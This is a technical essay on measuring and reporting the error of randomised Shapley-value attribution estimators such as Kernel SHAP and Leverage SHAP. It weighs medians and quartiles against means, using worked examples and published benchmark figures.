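# Reporting the error of randomised attribution estimators: medians, quartiles and averages over seeds and test points

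## Randomised attribution estimators and why one run is not enough

Attribution methods divide the output of a machine-learning model among the things that went into it, most often the input features. Suppose a bank's model puts one applicant's risk of default at 30%, against an average of 20%. An attribution method assigns part of the ten-point difference to income, part to age, part to existing debts, and so on. The best-known rule for the division is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced into game theory in the early 1950s. Each added feature doubles the number of model evaluations needed to calculate it exactly. Software therefore usually estimates it from a random sample of those evaluations, so two runs on the same prediction can give different answers.

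Researchers who design such estimators compare them by their error, and one comparison can produce hundreds of errors, one for each run on each explained prediction. To fit these into a table or plot, some researchers report the median and quartiles, some the mean, and some a confidence interval. The choice matters if it changes which estimator looks better or hides how much of a result was due to chance.

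### The Shapley value and its cost

Game theorists speak of players who form coalitions. A value function $v$ assigns a number $v(S)$ to every set $S$ of players; when the players are features, $v(S)$ is the model's output with only the features in $S$ present. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For $n$ players, Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, give a formula that can be arranged by the size $k$ of the coalition:

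$$\phi_i = \frac1n \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{k}^{-1} \sum_{|S| = k,\; i \notin S} \bigl[\, v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \,\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is what player $i$ adds by joining $S$. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of size $k$ that exclude player $i$, so the formula first averages within each size from 0 to $n-1$ and then gives all sizes equal weight. The players' values add up to $v([n]) - v(\emptyset)$, the total to be divided, where $[n]$ is the set of all players.

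Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so we have to define what it means for a feature to be absent. In the simplest version, the features in $S$ keep their values from the test point (the input whose prediction the method explains), and the rest take values from a fixed baseline input. A common alternative averages the model's output over many background rows from the data. The players can also be training examples. Then $v(S)$ is the loss of a model trained on $S$ alone, so each evaluation of $v$ requires one training run.

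The formula needs $v$ on all $2^n$ subsets, which means 8 subsets for three players and about a billion for thirty. The largest game in the benchmark from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) has 101 features from a crime data set and therefore about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ subsets. In the paper's main comparison, the estimators had a budget of roughly 11,000 evaluations for this game.

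### Two ways to sample

One family of estimators samples random orders of the players. In each order, the players join one at a time, and each is credited with the change in $v$ when it joins. A player's average credit over all $n!$ orders is exactly its Shapley value, so the average over a random sample of orders estimates that value. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009) developed a method of this kind in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, with a running time that grows only polynomially with the number of players. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that one pass through an order takes $n+1$ evaluations of $v$ and yields a credit for every player, because the value after one player joins is also the value before the next one does. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible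 samples is the true value. Its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of permutations, so its squared error is inversely proportional to the number of permutations.

Kernel SHAP, the most popular member of the other family, samples subsets. The Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted linear regression that predicts $v(S)$ from which players are in $S$, with the coefficients constrained to add up to $v([n]) - v(\emptyset)$. The full regression has a row for nearly every subset, so Kernel SHAP evaluates $v$ on a random selection of the rows and solves the smaller regression. This uses every evaluation to estimate every player's value, but introduces a small bias.

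In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) ran Kernel SHAP three times with identical settings on one row of a dry-bean data set and got three different sets of four top features. Over 20 runs with a budget of 200 evaluations, the overlap between the chosen sets was 0.74, where 1 means every run chose the same features. They trace the instability to how the standard software chooses which feature subsets to evaluate. With 15 features and 1,200 evaluations, it evaluates all 240 subsets that have only one or two features present or absent, then draws the other 960 at random from the remaining 32,526.

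Their remedy is to fill one layer of subsets completely before starting the next and, with a suitable budget, to remove the randomness altogether. This makes the explanation repeatable but not necessarily accurate, because an estimator that returns the same wrong answer every time has no spread but still has an error. Disagreement between runs therefore understates the error of a biased estimator.

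Runs can also disagree for reasons other than estimation error. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) show two reruns for one refused loan applicant that used the same model and explained the same prediction but shared none of their top three features. Their advice to treat a single SHAP output as one draw from a distribution is sound, but each rerun also drew a fresh background of 100 rows, which changes the value function and therefore the true Shapley values. Hwang and colleagues discuss this and warn that their seeds did not always control Kernel SHAP's own draws of subsets, so the two sources of disagreement are hard to separate in their data. A test of estimation error should hold the background fixed, as Mitchell and colleagues did when they repeated each experiment 25 times.

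### Measuring error against a known truth

Measuring an estimator's error requires the exact values, and there are two common ways to get them. For small games, a computer can enumerate all the subsets. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) does this for neural networks with fewer than 30 features. For larger games, researchers switch to models made of decision trees, because Tree SHAP can use the trees' structure to compute exact Shapley values quickly. The algorithm, described in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), takes time of order $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves on a tree and $D$ the maximum depth. Musco and Witter use 100 trees of depth 4, which have at most 16 leaves each, so $TLD^2$ is at most 25,600 however many features the data have.

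This shortcut requires the ground truth and the estimator to use the same value function. Tree SHAP supports two, one that follows the splits the trees learned in training and one that fills in absent features from a reference data set. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that they give different attributions whenever features are correlated. If the ground truth uses one and the estimator uses the other, the measured error of every method in the comparison includes a difference that no budget can remove. Fumagalli and colleagues avoid this by using the reference-data version for both.

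Testing only on tree models can also hide an estimator's large errors on other models. FFD-RD, one of the methods in the same comparison, assumes that interactions among five or more features are exactly zero. On a tree model with 30 features, its error was about a sixth of that of OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues propose. On DistilBERT, a neural network for text, its error was about 35 times OddSHAP's.

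When neither method is available, as with the neural networks they trained on tabular data, Mitchell and colleagues use the average of the estimates over 25 trials in place of the true value. This average is a reasonable substitute, but it also has some sampling error.

Given the true attributions $\phi$ and the estimate $\tilde\phi$, both lists of $n$ numbers, the relative squared error is

$$\frac{\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2}{\|\phi\|^2} = \frac{\sum_i (\tilde\phi_i - \phi_i)^2}{\sum_i \phi_i^2}$$

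An error of 0.01 means that the estimate misses the truth by a tenth of the truth's length. Estimating zero for every feature gives an error of exactly 1. Some papers don't divide by the truth's squared length and report the plain mean squared error instead. This doesn't change how two methods rank on a single test point, since both errors have the same divisor. Across several test points it can change the ranking, because the plain version gives most weight to predictions with large attributions, while the relative version can become very large on predictions whose attributions are all close to zero.

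### A game with three players

In a game with three players, let $v(S) = 1$ when players 1 and 2 are both in $S$ and 0 otherwise. Player 3 never changes $v$, and players 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so those two split the total of 1 equally and the true values are $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$. The formula gives the same value for player 1, who adds 0 to the empty set and to $\{3\}$, and 1 to $\{2\}$ and to $\{2,3\}$, for an average of $\tfrac13(0 + \tfrac12 + 1) = \tfrac12$.

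Now estimate the values from permutations. In the order 1, 2, 3 the value stays at 0 when player 1 joins, rises to 1 when player 2 joins and stays there, so player 2 gets all the credit. In general, whichever of players 1 and 2 comes later takes the whole unit, and each comes later in half of the six orders. Every sampled permutation is thus a coin toss between $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Three independent permutations give three tosses:

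| Times player 1 takes the credit | Estimate | Probability | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 1/8 | 1 |
| 1 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 3/8 | 1/9 |
| 2 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 3/8 | 1/9 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 1/8 | 1 |

For the second row, the squared distance from the truth is $(1/6)^2 + (1/6)^2 = 1/18$ and the squared length of the truth is $1/2$, so the ratio is $1/9$. The error is therefore 1 with probability 1/4 and 1/9 with probability 3/4. The mean error is $\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac19 = \tfrac13$, which is not the error of any single run, and the median is $1/9$.

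Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The median is 1/9, the error that someone who runs the estimator once will probably see. It does not reflect the one run in four that gives all the credit to a single player. The mean does include those runs, and with $r$ permutations it equals exactly $1/r$, but no single run has an error equal to the mean.

In this example, a small change to the estimator removes the variation between runs. If the estimator follows each order with its reverse, player 1 gets the credit in one and player 2 in the other, so two permutations always give the exact answer. This method is called antithetic sampling, and Mitchell and colleagues found it the best of the existing permutation methods in all their experiments on tree models. On real models it reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

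### Two methods, one run each

Suppose method A has half the expected error of method B. In the three-player game, both could be plain permutation sampling, with A using twice as many permutations. A gap of this size is realistic, since Musco and Witter report about the same advantage for their own Leverage SHAP, a modification of Kernel SHAP. If we run each method once, with independent random draws, and declare the one with the smaller error the winner, how often does the worse method win?

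With many permutations the split between players 1 and 2 is close to a Gaussian variable, and the error, being its square, is close to a squared Gaussian. Measure errors in units of B's expected error. Then B's error is $Z_B^2$ and A's is $Z_A^2/2$, where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are independent standard Gaussians. A loses when $Z_A^2/2 > Z_B^2$, that is, when $|Z_B/Z_A| < 1/\sqrt2$. The pair $(Z_A, Z_B)$ is a point in the plane that is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The directions in which A loses are those within $\arctan(1/\sqrt2)$, or 35.3 degrees, of the horizontal axis. Out of each quarter-turn of 90 degrees that is a share of

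$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.39$$

A method with half the error loses a one-run comparison 39% of the time.

That is close to the worst case for a gap of this size, because the two players' errors are equal and opposite, so the whole error lies along a single direction. With more features, the error is a sum over several directions, and unusually large and small terms partly offset each other. With $k$ independent directions of equal variance, A's chance of having the larger error is the probability that the ratio of two independent chi-squared variables with $k$ degrees of freedom exceeds 2.

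| Independent directions | Chance that the better method loses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 6.5% |
| 50 | below 1% |

The same table applies to repeated runs, because averaging $k$ independent runs with one direction each adds up $k$ squared Gaussians, just as one run with $k$ directions does. Ten runs therefore reduce the chance of a wrong verdict from 39% to 14%, which many readers would still consider too high.

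One run can give the wrong verdict even on a data set with 101 features. Estimates that add up to the right total leave 100 directions for the error. If the error had the same variance in each direction, the chance of a wrong verdict would be below one in a thousand, but equal variances are an optimistic assumption. If one direction carries half of the expected error and the other 99 share the rest, A loses about one comparison in six. The number of directions that contribute substantially to the error depends on the model and the test point, and it cannot be determined from a single run.

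### Summarising many errors

Researchers therefore repeat the experiment and summarise the resulting errors. For example, five runs of one estimator on one test point might give relative squared errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.38.

The mean of the five errors is their sum divided by five, 0.10, and four of the five lie below it. The median is the middle value, 0.03, and it would be the same if the largest error were 38. The first and third quartiles, here 0.02 and 0.06, cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the list, and the median is the second quartile. Software packages interpolate quartiles slightly differently on short lists. The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the first and third quartiles, 0.04.

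The standard deviation measures spread around the mean. Squaring the five deviations from the mean of 0.10, adding them, dividing by four and taking the square root gives about 0.16, almost all of it due to the one large error. The standard error is the standard deviation that the computed mean would have if the whole five-run experiment were repeated many times. For independent runs, the usual estimate is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here about 0.07. With twenty runs instead of five, the standard error would roughly halve, whereas the standard deviation and the IQR would settle towards fixed values because they describe the runs, not the precision of an average. The two kinds of error bar look identical in a plot, so under the NeurIPS conference checklist, which Witter and colleagues reproduce with their paper, authors should make clear whether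 a bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error.

One more complication arises because experiments rarely stop at one test point. The full result for one estimator at one budget is a table. Write $e(s,t)$ for the error under seed $s$, the number that fixes the random draws, at test point $t$. Each row of the table belongs to a seed and each column to a test point, as in this invented example:

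| | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=1$ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| $s=2$ | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| $s=3$ | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The values in a column differ only because of the seed, since they all concern the same prediction. Each row shows one seed's results for different predictions, some of which are much harder to explain than others. Here the third is the hardest under every seed. Mitchell and colleagues use 25 seeds and 10 predictions, and combine each seed's results into a single mean squared error before they look at the spread across seeds. Fumagalli and colleagues show the spread across 30 predictions.

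Published papers summarise their results in three ways. Some report the median with quartiles, as Musco and Witter do over 100 runs and Fumagalli and colleagues do over explained predictions. Others report the mean. Witter and colleagues plot it over ten runs, and *Adalina* (2026), a paper on a newer estimator, gives it over ten seeds with a standard deviation. A third group reports the uncertainty of the comparison. Mitchell and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval around each method's error, and *Shapley Valuation of Finite-Copy Quantum Data Depends on Physical Access* (2026) gives an interval around the difference between two procedures on matched seeds.

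## The case for the median and quartiles

Musco and Witter make the fullest use of the median and quartiles. They compare Kernel SHAP, an optimised version from the SHAP software library, and their own Leverage SHAP on eight data sets with 4 to 101 features. For a data set with $n$ features, the budget starts at $5n$ evaluations and doubles up to $160n$, and they run each estimator 100 times at every budget. All runs on a data set use the same fitted model, but each run picks its own test point and makes fresh random draws. In the main plot, a line shows the median of the 100 errors and a shaded band extends from the first quartile to the third.

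Leverage SHAP differs from Kernel SHAP mainly in how it samples subsets. The leverage score of a row measures how strongly a regression's fit depends on that row. In the regression behind Shapley values, a subset of size $s$ has a leverage score of $1/\binom{n}{s}$, so sampling in proportion to the scores gives every subset size the same total probability. Kernel SHAP instead favours very small and very large subsets. Leverage SHAP also draws each subset together with its complement and never draws a subset twice, so it is exact with a budget of $2^n$. IRIS, a data set of flower measurements, has four features, so this takes 16 evaluations, fewer than the smallest budget in the study.

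### The reason in the footnote

Musco and Witter justify their choice in a footnote, where they write that the mean minus the standard deviation is negative for the small errors in their experiments. Their error axis is logarithmic and cannot show zero or negative values, so a band of one standard deviation either side of the mean would have no lower edge. The five errors in the earlier example, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16, have the same problem.

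The standard deviation can exceed the mean because the errors are asymmetric, not because they are small. If errors cannot fall below zero and lie symmetrically around their mean, none can exceed twice the mean, so the standard deviation is at most equal to the mean. The size of the errors doesn't matter, because multiplying every error by 1,000 also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by 1,000, and their difference keeps its sign. For example, Kernel SHAP on IRIS has a mean error of 0.0326 at a budget of $10n$, which is not small by the standards of the study, but its published mean and quartiles imply a standard deviation of at least about 0.039.

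The footnote is also an argument against one kind of band, not against the mean. A band of one standard error either side of the mean never extends below zero, because the standard error of non-negative numbers is at most their mean. Musco and Witter use means elsewhere. Their headline result, a 50% reduction in error, comes from ratios of mean errors, and their plots of modified estimators show means over 100 runs.

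Quartiles show how much single runs vary, which a standard error does not, and they cannot be negative. The median is the natural line to draw through a band of quartiles, because the mean can lie outside it. For Leverage SHAP on the Adult data set, the mean error is 0.00416 and the third quartile is 0.00362, so a line through the means would pass above the band.

### Why squared errors are skewed

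The better argument for the median starts from the shape of the error distribution. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that the error of Kernel SHAP approaches a multivariate Gaussian as the number of sampled subsets grows, and they derived its covariance matrix. They checked this on a four-player game, repeating the estimate 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes. The predicted standard deviations already matched the observed ones at 256 draws. But that is a large sample for a game with only 16 subsets, so the match is weak evidence about estimates that use few draws relative to the number of subsets.

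If the error vector is Gaussian, its squared length is a weighted sum of squared Gaussians,

$$\sum_j \lambda_j Z_j^2,$$

with one term for each independent direction, where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$ and the $Z_j$ are independent standard Gaussians. The sum has mean $\sum_j \lambda_j$ and variance $2\sum_j \lambda_j^2$. Its standard deviation divided by its mean is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}, \qquad k = \frac{\bigl(\sum_j \lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

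We can call $k$ the effective number of directions. If the variances are equal, $k$ is the number of directions. It is about 4 in the earlier example of 100 directions, where one direction carries half of the expected error.

| Directions of equal variance | Mean ÷ median | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 0.20 |

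With ten or more equal directions, it makes little difference whether a paper reports the mean or the median. With one direction, the mean is more than twice the median, and 68% of runs have an error below the mean. The last column also gives the exact condition for Musco and Witter's problem. At a single test point with Gaussian errors, the mean minus the standard deviation is negative only if the effective number of directions is below two.

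Gaussian errors at one test point can produce a mean-to-median ratio of at most 2.2. A higher ratio means that the errors have heavier tails than squared Gaussians or that the runs mix easy and hard test points. Mixing test points can raise the ratio even when the estimator has no randomness. If 60 test points had an error of 0.0001 with every seed and 40 had an error of 0.1, the mean would be about 400 times the median.

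Musco and Witter's figures for Kernel SHAP at a budget of $10n$ show how often this matters:

| Data set | Features | Mean | Median | Third quartile | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 4 | 0.0326 | 0.000259 | 0.034 | 126 |
| California | 8 | 0.0300 | 0.0177 | 0.0417 | 1.7 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.0592 | 0.0237 | 0.0545 | 2.5 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.0596 | 0.0412 | 0.0844 | 1.4 |
| Correlated | 60 | 0.0471 | 0.0405 | 0.0556 | 1.2 |
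| Independent | 60 | 0.0269 | 0.0207 | 0.0315 | 1.3 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0542 | 0.0380 | 0.0789 | 1.4 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.118 | 0.0876 | 0.139 | 1.3 |

On most of the data sets the gap is modest, but larger than expected from the number of features. Sixty features leave 59 directions, which would give a ratio of 1.01 if all had the same variance. The ratio of 1.2 on Correlated is closer to what four or five directions of equal variance would give, though test points of unequal difficulty could also produce it.

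IRIS has four features, which leave three directions, and no choice of three variances gives a ratio of 126. Differences between test points are a likely cause. Musco and Witter measured these differences with a quantity $\gamma$, which compares what the best linear fit to the value function misses with what it captures. It is zero when every feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of which others are present, and all three estimators become less accurate as it grows. On IRIS its quartiles over 100 runs are 0.000234, 0.142 and 0.991, so the third is more than 4,000 times the first. But variation in $\gamma$ can't be the whole explanation, because the third quartile of $\gamma$ is 7 times its median, while the third quartile of the error is 131 times its median. The remaining gap could come from heavy tails or from differences between test points that $\gamma$ misses, and 100 errors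 with one run per test point are not enough to separate the two.

Neither the mean nor the median is satisfactory as a single number for IRIS. The mean lies just below the third quartile, so nearly three quarters of the runs had errors smaller than the mean, most of them much smaller. The median alone would suggest that the estimator is accurate to within 2% of the length of the true attributions, but in a quarter of the runs the distance was above 18%. Reporting the quartiles shows this spread, since a reader who sees 0.000259 next to 0.034 can tell that these runs have no typical error.

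The median also gives the same result whether it is taken before or after a square root or logarithm, which matters when a squared error is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The square root of the median squared error is the median distance between estimate and truth, and the logarithm of the median is the median of the logarithms. With an even number of runs this holds only approximately, because software averages the two middle values. It does not hold for means. The five errors from the earlier example have a mean of 0.10, whose square root is 0.32, but the mean of their square roots is 0.26. Two papers that use the same data can therefore rank two methods differently if one reports the mean squared error and the other the mean unsquared error. Medians would give the same ranking in both papers, apart from the small effect of averaging the two middle values.

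### A guarantee about a quantile

Musco and Witter prove a guarantee for Leverage SHAP that also concerns quantiles. Choose an accuracy $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With an expected budget of order

$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\epsilon\delta},$$

the estimate satisfies

$$\frac{\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2}{\|\phi\|^2} \le \epsilon\gamma$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is the same as saying that the $1-\delta$ quantile of the error is at most $\epsilon\gamma$. Setting $\delta = 1/2$ gives a bound on the median, and $\delta = 1/4$ gives a bound on the third quartile. A plot of these two quantiles against the budget therefore shows the kind of quantity that the theorem limits. The match is not perfect, because the theorem applies to one test point with its own $\gamma$, whereas the plot pools 100 runs on different test points.

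The two terms in the budget come from two steps of the proof. In the first, Musco and Witter show that the sampled regression resembles the full one in every direction. The chance that it doesn't shrinks exponentially as the budget grows, so a smaller $\delta$ costs only a logarithm. The second step limits the noise that comes from the part of the value function that a linear fit misses. Here they calculate the expected squared size of the noise, which is at most $n/m$ times the squared size of that missed part, and then apply Markov's inequality. For a quantity $X$ that is never negative and any threshold $a > 0$,

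$$\Pr(X \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{a}.$$

By Markov's inequality, if the mean error is 0.01, at most a quarter of runs can have an error of 0.04 or more, because a larger share would push the mean above 0.01. Applied to the noise, with a threshold of $\epsilon$ times the squared size of the missed part, the inequality gives a failure probability of at most $n/(m\epsilon)$, up to a constant. This is below $\delta$ once $m$ exceeds $n/(\epsilon\delta)$. Moving from the third quartile ($\delta = 0.25$) to the 99th percentile ($\delta = 0.01$) therefore multiplies this part of the budget by 25.

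That penalty is mostly an artefact of the proof. Markov's inequality uses only the mean and has to hold for every non-negative distribution, including heavy-tailed ones. For a single squared Gaussian, the 99th percentile is 6.6 times the mean, but the inequality only guarantees it is at most 100 times the mean.

The guarantee favours the median over the mean less than it first appears to, because its $1/\delta$ term comes from a bound on an average. By Markov's inequality, the median error is at most twice the mean, so a bound on the mean also gives a bound on the median, but the reverse is false, as IRIS shows. Witter and colleagues later proved a guarantee of the same form for their own estimators, with a budget proportional to $n/(\epsilon\delta)$, and they plot means over ten runs.

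Musco and Witter's argument does not bound the mean error because its first step can fail. When the sampled regression does not resemble the full one, the theorem sets no limit on the error, and a mean would have to include those runs. Kernel SHAP has a more basic problem. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that independent draws always have some chance of producing a set of subsets that does not determine the attributions uniquely, and they conclude that one cannot even ask whether the estimator is unbiased. The mean error is also undefined unless the software adds a rule for choosing among the solutions. If we count every such run as an infinite error, the median stays finite as long as these runs make up fewer than half of the total. This is a sound argument for quantiles, although such runs should be very rare at the budgets people normally use. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms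 to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, 2025) now gives guarantees for Kernel SHAP at finite budgets too.

### What the band shows

A quartile band contains the middle half of the runs, so it shows what error to expect from running the estimator once. Readers who are used to confidence intervals can easily misread it as showing how precisely the experiment has estimated the median.

In the earlier example, method A has half the expected error of method B, and each has a single direction of error. In units of B's expected error, B's band extends from 0.10 to 1.32 and A's from 0.05 to 0.66. The bands overlap over most of A's range, even though A is better by construction. With 10,000 runs of each method, we would know both medians to within about 5%, but the bands would overlap just as much. Overlapping bands are therefore no evidence of a tie. To judge whether the methods differ, a paper needs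 an interval around each median or, better, around the difference between the methods.

Musco and Witter read their quartile bands correctly when they compare the third quartile of Leverage SHAP's error with the median error of the optimised Kernel SHAP. The two are roughly equal on the Correlated and Independent datasets, so three quarters of the Leverage SHAP runs had an error below a level that only about half of the optimised Kernel SHAP runs stayed below. This comparison is about single runs, which quartile bands are well suited to describe.

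For squared Gaussian errors, the median is less precise than the mean, although it is more robust. With 100 runs and one direction, the standard error of the median is about 23% of its value, compared with 14% for the mean. With ten equal directions, the figures are about 6% and 4.5%. The median is more precise than the mean only when the tails are heavier than those of squared Gaussian errors.

### When the quartiles jump

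Quartiles can also be unstable in a way that many more runs barely improve. Bernstein (2025), in *Robust statistics for rejection-sampling timings*, gives the example of tossing a fair coin until it comes up heads and counting the tosses. The count is 1 with probability 1/2, so the true median lies between 1 and 2, and by convention is 1.5. The median of a large sample is almost always 1 or 2, with about equal chances, depending on whether slightly more or slightly less than half of the counts are 1.

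The same thing happens in Bernstein's benchmarks of cryptographic software. One program generates a key by drawing random matrices until it finds an invertible one, and each draw succeeds 28.9% of the time. After two attempts, 49.4% of the runs have finished, so the median falls close to the jump between two attempts and three. In 93 timings the sample median was about 270 million processor cycles, while the true median is about 320 million. Bernstein notes that even with 10,000 timings, either value could easily appear.

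Attribution errors can form clusters too. In the three-player game from the previous section, with three sampled permutations, the error is 1/9 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so the third quartile falls exactly on the jump between them. In an experiment with 100 runs, the third quartile is 1/9 a little less than half of the time and 1 about equally often, so two careful researchers could publish values that differ by a factor of nine. Errors on real models are rarely so discrete, but a mixture of easy and hard test points can produce a similar gap. For Kernel SHAP on IRIS, the error rises 131-fold between the 50th and the 75th of the 100 sorted runs, so somewhere in that range moving a few places must change the error a great deal.

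Bernstein's remedy replaces each quartile with an average over the nearby part of the sorted list. The second "stabilized quartile", which replaces the median, is the mean of the values between the 3/8 and 5/8 points. The first and third use the windows from 1/8 to 3/8 and from 5/8 to 7/8. In the three-player game, half of the errors in the upper window are 1/9 and the other half are 1, so the stabilized third quartile is usually within about 0.15 of 5/9. Stabilized quartiles are somewhat less robust than ordinary ones. Extreme values must make up a quarter of the data to distort an ordinary third quartile without limit, but only an eighth to do the same to the stabilized one.

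Bernstein compared the second stabilized quartile with the ordinary median on about 2.5 million sets of timings from one computer. The two differed by more than 1% in about 5,900 sets, or one in 400. Such differences could be more common for attribution errors, because most software timings are much steadier, but a researcher can check for the problem by plotting the sorted errors.

Bernstein says explicitly that none of this is a reason to go back to the mean. In his benchmarks, very long timings often come from outside the program, for example when a network packet interrupts the computer, and a good summary should ignore them. This argument applies only partly to attribution, because a very large error there usually comes from the estimator itself, and a median can hide it if it is rare.

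## The case for the mean

Much of the theory of attribution estimators concerns the expected squared error, which is the average over all of an estimator's possible random draws. The mean error over a set of runs estimates this directly, so researchers can use simple rules to predict errors they have not measured. The mean also reflects bad runs, which a median is largely unaffected by.

### Errors that add up

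The error in one feature's attribution has two parts: the distance of this estimate from the estimator's own average, and the distance of that average from the truth, which is the bias. Squaring their sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. Adding up the features gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|^2 \;=\; \sum_i \operatorname{Var}(\tilde\phi_i) \;+\; \sum_i \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\tilde\phi_i]-\phi_i\bigr)^2 .$$

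Means add up over features even if the features' errors depend on one another, as they do in Kernel SHAP, where the attributions must sum to a fixed total. Means also add up over test points.

Unlike medians, means add across features. If two features have independent Gaussian errors with mean 0 and variance 1, each squared error has a mean of 1 and a median of 0.45, while the sum of the two squared errors has a mean of 2 and a median of 1.39.

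For an unbiased average of $M$ independent samples, the bias is zero and each variance is inversely proportional to $M$, so twice as many samples halve the expected error. The median can rise when samples are added. The three-player game from the first section shows this:

| Permutations | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.111 |

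A fourth permutation improves the estimator on average but more than doubles its median error. This is a small-sample effect, because with many permutations the errors become nearly Gaussian and the median error falls in proportion to the mean error.

Nearly the same rule applies to Kernel SHAP, although it is not an unbiased average. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that weighted averages and least-squares estimators have the same leading error term, a variance divided by the number $m$ of sampled subsets. The remainder, including the squared bias, is relatively small once $m$ exceeds the number of players $n$ by a factor that grows like a power of $\log n$.

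### Predicting errors and budgets

The rule uses the mean error from a pilot experiment to predict how many evaluations a target error requires. If the mean error is 0.04 with 500 evaluations, reducing it to 0.01 requires about 2,000.

The formula can also predict how two estimators will compare. In *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) propose an estimator called CMCS, which draws one random subset and measures how the value changes when each player joins or leaves it. This yields $n$ credits for $n+1$ evaluations, while permutation sampling yields $n$ credits for $n$ evaluations if $v(\emptyset)$ is known. Each player's credits have the same variance under both methods, so with 14 features CMCS should have a mean squared error about 7% higher for the same number of evaluations. In the experiments the two errors were nearly equal,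 as the formula predicts.

Designers also use the formula to improve estimators. Subtracting a constant $\gamma$ from every value of $v$ leaves the Shapley values unchanged, but *Adalina* proves that the expected squared error of one family of estimators depends on the average of $(v(S)-\gamma)^2$. The best constant is therefore the average of $v$, which the algorithm estimates from the subsets it has already evaluated. The same analysis shows that sampling each subset together with its complement lowers the mean error if the product of their two values is positive on average, and can raise it otherwise.

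The variance part of the error can be estimated without knowing the true attributions. *SIM-Shapley* (2025), a paper on an iterative relative of Kernel SHAP, uses this estimate in a stopping rule. The algorithm stops when the largest standard error across features is small compared with the range of the attributions. This rule cannot detect bias, which the paper treats as negligible.

Forecasts become harder when the number of players changes, because the true values change too. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) studies games whose players are whole data sets, and proves that the value of one data set among $I$ typically shrinks like $\log I / I$. In the paper's model, a data set adds at most order $1/k$ to a coalition of $k$ others, so its credit in a random permutation has a variance of order $1/I$ at most. With $M$ permutations,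 the relative squared error is then of order $I/(M\log^2 I)$. By this formula, going from 100 to 1,000 data sets at the same relative error takes about 4.4 times as many permutations, each of which needs ten times as many evaluations.

The error can also fall faster than the $1/m$ rule implies. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), a paper on a causal version of the Shapley value, gives mean relative errors for Leverage SHAP averaged over several data sets. When the budget quadrupled, the mean fell from 0.15 to 0.0062, a factor of 24 instead of 4. One likely reason is that Leverage SHAP samples without repeats, so the error falls faster once a large share of the subsets has been sampled. Another is that a regression with barely more rows than features can be much less accurate than the rule implies.

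### Who bears the cost of a bad run

A researcher may run an estimator 100 times, but someone who wants an explanation usually runs it once. That person bears the risk of a bad run and, without the true values, has no direct way to recognise one.

Suppose method A has an error of 0.01 in 95% of runs and 1 in the other 5%, while method B always has an error of 0.03. A has the lower median error, 0.01 against 0.03, but its mean error is $0.95 \cdot 0.01 + 0.05 \cdot 1 = 0.0595$, which is higher than B's 0.03. A's quartiles don't show the large errors, since all three are 0.01.

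If the harm from a wrong explanation is proportional to its squared error, the mean is proportional to the expected harm per user, and B is the better choice. This assumption is reasonable for small errors. If harm is a smooth function with its minimum at the true attributions, its slope there is zero, so it grows roughly with the square of a small error. But this argument doesn't apply to large errors, which account for almost all of A's mean.

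A user who can run A three times can also avoid most of the risk by taking the middle of the three estimates for each feature. At least two of the three runs are good 99.3% of the time, and each middle value then lies between two good estimates, which keeps the total error at or below 0.02. This takes three times as much computation, but it makes a low median more useful to someone who can repeat the run.

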